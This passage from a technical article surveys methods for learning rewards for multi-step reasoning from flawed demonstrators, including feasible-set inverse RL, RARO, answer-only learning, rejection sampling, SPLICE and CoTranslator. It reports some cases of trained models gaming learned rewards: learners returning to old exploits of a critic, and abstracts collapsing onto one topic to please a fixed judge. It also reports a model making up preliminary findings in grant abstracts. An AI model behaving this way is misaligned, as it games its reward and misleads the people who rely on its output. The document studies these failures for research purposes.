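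In a simple example, five solvers each know a different arithmetic tool: add, subtract, multiply, divide or power. When a problem needs a tool they don't know, they write "unknown". Each tool is needed equally often, and we treat every call as a separate problem. The true reward is 0.2 for each correct call and 0 for "unknown". A perfect solver averages 0.2 and each specialist averages 0.04, so each specialist has a gap of 0.16.

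Maximum entropy IRL does badly here because, for each tool, four of the five solvers write "unknown". With β = 1, it assigns "unknown" a reward ln(4) = 1.39 higher than that of the correct call.

The reverse reward is also feasible under the five constraints alone. It gives 0.2 for each "unknown" and nothing for a correct call, so each specialist earns 0.16 out of a possible 0.2. That gap of 0.04 is well within the declared 0.16.

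A rule for choosing among the feasible rewards determines the direction. Kim and colleagues take a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse than the demonstrators, and choose the reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms the baseline by the most. If the baseline always writes "unknown", correct calls are the only thing the specialists produce more often than the baseline, so the rule rewards correct calls even though each is rare.

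On its own, the rule could put the whole reward on addition. The constraints prevent this when every ε is 0.16, because the four solvers who can't add would have a gap of 0.2. Under these constraints, only the true reward gives the largest possible advantage over the baseline. Complementary competence helps because each specialist shows the correct call for one tool, and the limits on the other specialists' gaps force the reward to spread over all five.

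### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure recovery by how far the truly best policy could fall short of optimal under any reward that is still feasible. If this worst-case error is zero, the truly best policy is optimal under every feasible reward. Both of their theorems assume that the declared bounds are true, so the bounds don't exclude the right rewards.

One theorem covers demonstrators who come close to the best policy. Let d be the *occupancy* of a policy, meaning the discounted share of time it spends on each action in each state, and let d\* be that of the best policy. For any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies, with the same weighted average of their bounds,

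$$\text{worst-case error} \le \lVert d - d^{*}\rVert_1 + \varepsilon.$$

For a solver that makes one choice per problem, chooses wrongly 2% of the time and has a declared gap of 0.02, the bound is 0.06. For the five specialists, the average occupancy matches the best policy on only a fifth of calls, so the bound is 1.6 + 0.16 = 1.76. This is useless because no gap can exceed 1.

The coverage theorem is supposed to handle such cases. Take a wrong reward r̃ under which the best policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem asks for a right reward r′ and a demonstrator k such that moving from r′ to r̃ helps the best policy more than it helps k. It also asks that k's gap under r′ be within δ of the declared ε_k. Then

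$$\text{gap}_k(\tilde r) = \text{gap}_{*}(\tilde r) + (\tilde r - r')\cdot(d^{*} - d_k) + \text{gap}_k(r') > \delta + 0 + (\varepsilon_k - \delta) = \varepsilon_k,$$

where gap\* is the best policy's own shortfall. Demonstrator k would fall short by more than declared, so r̃ isn't feasible. If every such wrong reward has a demonstrator like this, the worst-case error is at most δ. Nobody in the data has to be near-optimal, but the declared bounds have to be almost exact. A cautious overestimate of ε_k keeps the bound true and loses the guarantee.

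The coverage condition is also much harder to meet than it sounds. It requires the best policy to outperform at least one demonstrator even under a reward that is positive only for an action the best policy never takes. This is impossible because the best policy gets zero reward. The theorem therefore can't guarantee an error smaller than the share of time that some policy could spend on such an action. For the five specialists this share is 0.2, which equals the worst possible error, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The success in that example comes from the baseline and the constraints together.

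### When the other methods keep an error

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy and ranking methods can be badly wrong on data where their own method is nearly exact. In the maximum entropy example, one demonstrator nearly always chooses the correct action out of two and has a small declared gap. Many others always choose the wrong action and have a declared gap of 1. A bound of 1 allows any reward, so these demonstrators don't affect the feasible set. However, they all count in a likelihood, and enough of them will outweigh the good demonstrator at any fixed positive temperatures. This is an advantage of constraints, though the example includes a near-optimal demonstrator and the declared gaps identify it.

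The example for rankings is less convincing. It has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the middle one, and one always takes the worst. The data rank each of the first three above the last but omit the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middle ones. The ranking method gives the whole reward to the middle action because two comparisons support it. If we add the missing comparisons, it gives the whole reward to the best action. The example therefore shows that rankings can fail when they are incomplete. This is a reasonable concern when specialists are hard to rank, but T-REX normally has the full order.

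### The experiments

The grid world has 20 × 20 squares, a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry an agent elsewhere. The best policy specifies the right action at every portal entrance. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks as if it weren't there. Kim and colleagues measured how far the best policy under the inferred reward falls short, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
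|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

As the group of specialists grows, the error of the feasible-set method falls by almost 90%, even though no individual specialist gets any better. Maximum entropy hardly improves, because at each portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators do the wrong thing.

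Kim and colleagues say that the coverage theorem predicts this result, but the theorem can't guarantee an error as small as 0.043 here. Away from the portal entrances, the portal action leaves an agent where it is. A policy could walk to the middle of the grid and spend more than half of its discounted time there repeating that action, which the best policy never takes there. A low score alone also doesn't show that a learner could learn anything from a reward, since a constant reward would get a perfect 0. The selection rule avoids such rewards.

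The other experiment resembles the example with five specialists. Each problem needs a chain of one to five tool calls, and each of the five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" for the rest. Kim and colleagues used 2,000 problems to train the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to score calls. They tested whether it scored a perfect solution above one with a single wrong tool name. Averaged over groups of one to five demonstrators, it did so 70.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy and 50% for guessing.

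The figure was 75.2% with all five demonstrators and 63.7% with only one. So more than half of the advantage over guessing didn't depend on combining complementary skills, perhaps because the model already knew something about arithmetic tools.

This is the best evidence so far that rewards for multi-step solutions can be learned from demonstrators who all perform poorly, but it comes from an easy version of the problem. The demonstrators' mistakes are always the word "unknown", with the correct numbers still in place, and the baseline consists entirely of that same mistake. Real solvers write plausible false steps, and no ready-made policy produces all of those and nothing else. Kim and colleagues also didn't use the learned scores to train a model to solve problems, so we don't know whether the scores are good enough for that.

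### Where the bound comes from

Kim and colleagues set every ε to 0.1 in both experiments. They acknowledge that the true gaps may be unknown in practice, and suggest tuning ε by starting with a loose value and tightening it while watching performance on held-out data.

In the example of the five specialists, a bound ε that is somewhat too strict does less harm than one that is too loose. If ε is 0.2 instead of 0.16, a reward that gives credit only for addition is feasible, and it beats the baseline by as much as the true reward does. If ε is 0.1, the true reward is no longer feasible, but the chosen reward still scores every correct call 0.125 above "unknown". If ε is 0, all feasible rewards give correct calls and "unknown" the same score.

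A verifier can measure the gap for an outcome reward on problems with known answers, but in that case the reward is already known. For a reward that depends on the steps, someone would have to grade the steps, as Guo and colleagues' graduate students did. Grading a sample of solutions might be enough to roughly bound the gap, and it takes much less work than labelling every step in the training data.

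Even an exact bound on how far the demonstrators are from optimal can't reveal a mistake they all share. If they drop the minus sign 70% of the time, their gap from optimal is 0.7 under the true reward but only 0.3 under the reversed reward, so any bound loose enough to allow the true reward also allows the reversed one. Comparison with a baseline helps only if the baseline drops the sign more often than the demonstrators do. Comparison with a baseline that drops it half the time would support the reversed reward.

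Comparisons between demonstrators can help, and Kim and colleagues show how to add them as further linear constraints. Suppose two solvers are identical except that one keeps the sign 40% of the time and the other 20%. If we know that the first is better by some positive margin, keeping the sign must be worth more than dropping it, even though both solvers usually drop it.

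## Can the demonstrations be changed instead?

The methods so far try to better interpret the demonstrations unchanged. Developers can also change the demonstrations before a model learns from them. They can keep only the final answers and let the model find its own reasoning, or they can filter or repair the demonstrated reasoning. If this works, nobody has to decide whether a bad step was a mistake or a preference.

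### Learning from the answer alone

Suppose the record of Beth's problem contains only the question and the answer, 6. Supervised fine-tuning on this record would teach a model to write 6 immediately. A reasoning model writes a trace z before its answer a, so its probability of giving the demonstrator's answer to a question q is a sum over every trace that could lead there:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(z, a \mid q).$$

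Like the partition function, this sum has far too many terms to compute. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid it by using IRL. Their method, RARO, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It gives each answer a reward r(a, q) and trains the learner to maximise that reward, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π_ref. The best policy for this objective is

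$$\pi^{*}(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a,q)/\beta}.$$

RARO looks for the reward under which this policy makes the demonstrators' answers most likely. The gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\nabla r(a,q)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[\nabla r(a,q)]\Big).$$

This is the maximum-entropy gradient with whole answers in place of features. The trace z appears in neither term, so the learner's reasoning can take any form.

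In practice the reward comes from a *critic*, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The simplest critic is given one answer and predicts whether the demonstrator or the learner wrote it. As the learner improves, its answers become harder to tell apart from the demonstrator's, and its reward turns into noise. RARO therefore gives the critic both answers to the same question and has it pick the demonstrator's or declare a tie. On the two mathematical tasks, the rewards were as follows.

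| Critic's verdict | Critic earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the demonstrator's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the learner's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Reinforcement learning trains a single model in both roles at once. The pairwise comparison is a practical fix and doesn't follow from the derivation above.

The tie option matters most when the answers are equally good. If both are 6, a critic that guesses earns 0.5 on average, so declaring a tie earns it slightly more. The learner then gets a steady 0.6 instead of the result of a coin flip. On DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, the critic came to declare ties in about 70% of comparisons. Removing the option lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so this is only weak evidence that ties help.

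Other parts of the method seem to matter more. Accuracy fell to 35.4% when Cai and colleagues stopped showing the critic answers from earlier in training, because the learner could return to old exploits that the critic no longer detected. It fell to 35.9% when the critic had to judge without reasoning, and that critic ended up labeling every comparison a tie.

### How close it comes to a verifier

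RARO's other two tasks were Countdown, where the model had to combine four numbers to make 24, and poetry, where GPT-5 compared the model's poem with a published poem on the same prompt. The table shows accuracy for the mathematical tasks and, for poetry, the percentage of comparisons the model won.

| Task | Model size | Best baseline without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
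| Countdown | 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 2.3 | 7.8 | none exists |
| Poetry | 3B | 6.6 | 17.2 | none exists |
| Poetry | 7B | 5.9 | 25.0 | none exists |

RARO beats the best baseline by 13.7 points on Countdown and, with the largest model, by 8.2 points on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. On Countdown, it comes within about 3 points of training with a verifier. Checking whether an expression equals 24 takes only arithmetic, so the critic can largely replace a verifier. Checking a DeepMath answer often requires solving the problem, and the gap there is 7 to 10 points. On poetry, the 7-billion-parameter model still loses three out of four comparisons despite the improvement.

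RARO's gain on Countdown depends on how many tokens the model can use to reason. With 256 tokens, it scored 33.1%, below the 40.7% from fine-tuning on the answers. With 4,096 tokens, it scored 61.3%.

If the critic is the weak point, a stronger critic should help. Bou and colleagues tested this by using a separate model as the critic, which can be much larger than the learner. The critic receives one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it is a reference answer. If the learner's answer is properly formatted, its reward is this probability alone.

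| Task | Small judge | Large judge | Verifier | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| Chemical notation to formula | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 | 94.5 |

The larger judges match or beat the verifier. On the first two tasks the differences are within the margin of error, and the runs with a judge were also longer. On the chemistry task the judges' lead exceeds the margin of error. Bou and colleagues suggest the judge helps by giving partial credit. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, a verifier scores them all 0, while the judge can still score a near miss higher. But plain fine-tuning beat everything else on the chemistry task, so leaving the reasoning free isn't always the best use of good answers.

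The judge also has to keep learning. When Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts that would score well with a fixed judge, 125 of 128 abstracts ended up about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

### An answer better than the demonstrator's

RARO prompts the critic to say which of two mathematical answers is correct, but rewards it for picking the demonstrator's. Usually these are the same answer. To see what happens when they aren't, suppose the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the demonstrator and the learner make independent errors.

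Let the demonstrator be right 90% of the time and the learner 60%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the demonstrator with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.86.$$

The critic's best strategy is therefore to attribute the correct answer to the demonstrator. If the learner wrote it, the critic is wrong and the learner receives a reward of 1. So an occasional wrong demonstration does little harm here, whereas in R-AIRL it turns every correct learner trace for that problem into a negative example.

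If the learner improves to 95% accuracy, the same calculation gives 0.32, so the critic does better by attributing the wrong answer to the demonstrator, and the learner loses reward for answering correctly. This reversal begins once the learner's accuracy passes about 92%, so under these assumptions RARO can make a learner only slightly more accurate than its demonstrator.

The people who drop the minus sign 70% of the time are a worse case. If the learner drops it half the time, the critic learns to associate the missing sign with the demonstrators, so dropping it more often increases the learner's reward. This continues until the learner drops it about 66% of the time, after which the critic outputs ties. RARO copies the habit without exaggerating it, which is better than maximising the Boltzmann reward but no better than imitation.

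These are inferences from the payoffs, and the experiments couldn't have revealed either problem. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown answers, and Cai and colleagues kept only the problems it solved. DeepMath supplies reference answers, and the best learner got only 57.5% of its problems right. The poetry experiment comes closest to a test, since GPT-5 preferred the learner's poem a quarter of the time, but a critic that recognised the published poem would still have earned more by picking it.

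The critic seems to learn something about quality. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to choose between them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, although none of the answers came from a demonstrator. But they report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that they can't extract a stable set of criteria from it. This seriously limits its use for finding out what the demonstrators valued.

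An answer can also resemble a good one without being good. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. People with biomedical training mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of pairs. The model was given only the title, yet its abstracts describe preliminary findings. The demonstrators could report real results from their laboratories, but a learner that imitates their answers without their information has to make the results up.

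### Why copying the answers is unnecessary

RARO ignores the demonstrators' reasoning but still tries to reproduce their distribution over answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without reproducing that distribution. For example, someone who wants a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad needs one correct proof per problem and doesn't need to learn how often a particular contestant uses each possible proof.

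Joshi and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action and assume that the true reward belongs to a known list 𝓡 of candidate rules, each of which scores any answer to any question. They assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for fine-tuning requires that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, including its favourite wordings. When the demonstrator is always right, Joshi's assumption is strictly weaker than Foster's.

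In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a learner needs no demonstrations to always be right. But if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough to learn which answers the demonstrator would have picked.

Maximum likelihood can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose there are two candidate rules for problems like dividing −12 by 4. A strict rule accepts only the answer with the minus sign, and a lenient rule accepts the answer with or without it. The strict rule is true, but every demonstration keeps the sign, so both rules fit. A policy that matches the demonstrations on the questions it has seen and drops the sign on all others has the highest possible likelihood, because the lenient rule permits it. A real neural network would probably keep the sign because of how it generalises, but likelihood alone doesn't guarantee this.

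Restricting the learner to policies that choose evenly among the accepted answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true rule accepts ten answers and a false rule accepts nine, with only one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives that answer, its probability is 1/9 under the false rule and 1/10 under the true rule, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule. The learner then answers correctly one time in nine.

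Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that gives every rule a weight of 1 and processes the demonstrations one at a time:

1. Answer the question with whatever has the most total weight behind it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to 0.
3. Double the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner gets no feedback on whether its answer was right. Step 3 makes it cautious by giving more influence to the rules it has just failed to satisfy. In the minus-sign example, keeping the sign has a weight of 2 and dropping it has a weight of 1, so the learner keeps the sign from the beginning.

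This learner makes at most log₂|𝓡| mistakes if the demonstrator is always right. It chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so the weight added in step 3 can't exceed the weight removed in step 2, and the total never rises above |𝓡|. The true rule's weight doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed |𝓡|. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many correct answers each question has.

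For a demonstrator who falls short of optimal by Δ, the method adjusts the weights more gently. With m demonstrations, and leaving out constants and the confidence level, the learner then falls short of the demonstrator by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}.$$

The learner is still measured against the demonstrators' own performance. With no limit on Δ, the guarantee also has to hold for every rule on the list, since the learner never determines which one is true. Suppose the list has two opposite rules, "keep the sign" and "drop the sign". The people who drop the sign 70% of the time score 0.3 under the first and 0.7 under the second. To do at least as well under both, the learner must also drop the sign exactly 70% of the time, which means copying them. It can differ from the demonstrators only if their answers are mostly right.

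Joshi and colleagues say this isn't reward recovery, which they consider a harder problem that can't be solved from demonstrations alone. The algorithm also needs a separate weight for every rule, so nobody could run it as written on all the rules a large neural network can represent.

### Keeping only the correct traces

The simplest way to change the traces is *rejection sampling*. A developer lets the demonstrator attempt each problem, perhaps several times, and keeps only the traces with correct answers. Tang and colleagues write the result as

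$$P_{\text{kept}}(z \mid q) = \frac{P(z \mid q)\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ ends in the correct answer}]}{P(\text{correct} \mid q)}.$$

This removes the minus-sign habit completely if the final answer depends on the sign and the answer key is right. For the traces that survive, though, taking logarithms shows that

$$\log P_{\text{kept}}(z \mid q) = \log P(z \mid q) - \log P(\text{correct} \mid q).$$

Filtering raises the log-probability of every trace with a correct answer to a given problem by the same amount, so the relative frequencies of these traces stay the same. If we use these log-probabilities as a reward, as Li and colleagues do with a fine-tuned model, the difference in reward between a lucky guess and a sound derivation is the same as before. The filter therefore doesn't help with invalid traces that reach correct answers.

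Recovering the hard problems that a filter removes takes many more attempts. A demonstrator who succeeds 30% of the time needs 3.3 attempts per success on average, while one who succeeds 1% of the time needs 100. With a limit of 16 attempts per problem, the second demonstrator would produce no successful demonstration for 85% of such problems.

### Repairing a trace while it is being written

SPLICE, the method of Mahdavi and colleagues, tries to save the failed attempts. A 30-billion-parameter reasoning model acts as the demonstrator. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acts as a tutor and has a human-written reference solution. The tutor first divides the reference solution into substeps, and then the process runs as follows:

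1. The demonstrator writes a trace and a solution.
2. The tutor compares the solution with the reference several times, and accepts it only if every comparison passes.
3. If the solution fails, the tutor finds the last paragraph of the trace that did constructive work and deletes everything after it.
4. The tutor adds a hint about the next missing substep, worded to sound like the demonstrator's own thinking.
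5. The demonstrator continues from there.

Hints have five levels, from naming the next goal to carrying out the one step on which the demonstrator is stuck. They get stronger when the demonstrator stalls and weaker when it makes progress. If a trace for Beth's problem went wrong at "8 dozen make 86 cookies", the tutor would cut it after "8 dozen". A weak hint would be to find the total number of cookies, and the strongest would give the calculation, 8 × 12 = 96.

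Reasoning models often ignore text that someone else has inserted into their traces. So for the first 200 tokens after a hint, SPLICE prevents the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or writing words such as "Wait" and "But", which it tended to use to change the subject.

Cutting a trace before adding the hint solves the credit problem for repaired mistakes, because the failed continuation and its correction never appear together in the training data. But it also leaves fewer examples of recovering from an error. Some remain, because the tutor counts it as constructive when the demonstrator notices or repairs a mistake without help.

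Mahdavi and colleagues ran SPLICE on 2,500 competition problems. It produced accepted traces for 2,130 of them, including 768 that needed no hint. They removed 121 traces with defects such as garbled text from an automatic shortening step, then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on the rest. The table compares this student with one trained on the demonstrator's unedited traces and another trained only on the 768 traces that needed no hint.

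| Training traces | Number | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score (out of 7) | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more (of 1,440) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| Repaired | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

The repaired traces gave the best results on both kinds of problem. Their gain over the unedited traces has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 6.9 points on AIME and 0.09 to 0.27 on proofs. Their gain over correct-only traces is also clear on AIME, but the interval for the mean proof score, −0.01 to 0.23, includes zero. All three students are still poor at proofs, averaging about 1 out of 7.

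The comparison with correct-only traces favors SPLICE. The correct-only traces were filtered from a single attempt at each problem, whereas a developer seriously using rejection sampling would make many. They also formed a training set less than half the size of SPLICE's. And the repaired traces contain knowledge from the tutor, a much stronger model, so the gain might come more from that knowledge than from cutting and repairing. Mahdavi and colleagues haven't tested how weak the tutor could be.

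Cleaning the data was important. When the training data still included the 121 defective traces, the student scored 61.5% on AIME, which isn't clearly better than the 60.6% from unedited traces. Its mean proof score was slightly higher, at 1.21, but only 25 of its attempts scored 6 or more.

SPLICE uses supervised fine-tuning throughout and infers no reward. Applying IRL to its traces would be awkward, because no single policy wrote them. The demonstrator appears to have a good idea at just the right moment, but the idea came from a tutor who had seen the solution. The student learns this pattern and writes hints to itself in 30.5% of its proof attempts. It gives these passages an average log-probability of −0.06 per token, compared with −0.13 for most of its other text, so a reward based on raw log-probabilities would favor announcing a hint over ordinary reasoning. Attempts with hints score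 higher, but Mahdavi and colleagues didn't find that the hints cause this, and most of the difference disappears when they compare attempts at the same problem.

### Traces written backwards

Derivations written from a known answer are easier to get for hard problems, but they tend to skip necessary reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a strong reasoning model on its own traces of this kind sharply lowers its accuracy. In these traces, the model reasons backwards from the answer and often states it early. Filtering on final answers can't detect the problem, because every trace can end correctly. The drop in accuracy comes mainly from instructing the model to reason towards the answer, and much less from letting it see the answer.

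Tang and colleagues' CoTranslator tries to repair backward traces by rewriting them as forward ones. They collected about 35,700 pairs of backward and verified forward traces, each pair for the same problem, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to turn the backward trace into the forward one. The model receives only the backward trace, without the question or the answer as separate inputs, so that it can't skip the translation and solve the problem itself. It then rewrote backward traces for about 285,500 problems, and student models were trained on the rewritten traces. The table shows the students' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

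| Student | Backward traces | Translated traces | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.7 | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 36.9 | 39.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.7 | 30.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 36.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.9 | 32.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 31.3 | 32.0 | 39.5 |

Translation helps every student, but by very different amounts. Tang and colleagues emphasise that the two 4-billion-parameter students reach 95% of the accuracy that rejection sampling gives, with 36% of the computation. The four larger students reach only about 82%, and translation adds less than a point for the two Qwen2.5-Math models. For most of these students, rejection sampling still gives clearly better data if the developer has enough computing power for it.

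Translation helped most when the backward traces were very bad. When the teacher was Kimi-K3, which tends to reveal the answer early, the smallest student scored 7.4% when trained on backward traces and 26.2% when trained on translated ones. According to another language model's labels, the translated traces also contain fewer shortcuts that depend on knowing the answer. Nobody checked each step, so the translated traces could still contain invalid reasoning.

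Training a model to write reasoning backward from the answer may work better than prompting one to do it. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains such a model on both correct and incorrect attempts so it learns the difference. Fine-tuning on its traces improved results on hard problems that the original model never solved and that rejection sampling would have discarded. This is consistent with the evidence against answer-conditioned traces, because the trained model had learned from real attempts what successful reasoning looks like. CoTranslator's paired traces provide similar information.

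### What someone still has to supply

All of these methods replace an assumption about the demonstrator's reasoning with a requirement for good reference material.

| Method | Reference material | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| RARO | A good answer to every question | A critic that can recognise good answers |
| Rejection sampling | A verifier, or a correct answer to every question | A demonstrator who sometimes succeeds |
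| SPLICE | A full solution to every problem | A capable tutor |
| CoTranslator | A correct answer to every question | Verified forward traces for about an eighth of the questions |

This is often a good trade, because one reference answer can serve for any number of traces, and checking it takes much less work than labelling every step. For poems, grant proposals and other open-ended writing, RARO's requirement is the only one in the table that developers can easily meet, because good examples exist but there is no verifier or single correct answer.

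Reference material can also be wrong, as Ansari and colleagues' reviewers found with physics questions. If the answer key drops a minus sign, rejection sampling would keep the traces that also drop it and discard the correct ones. SPLICE's tutor would reject a solution that correctly reached −3, cut the trace before that line, and give increasingly strong hints until the demonstrator wrote 3.
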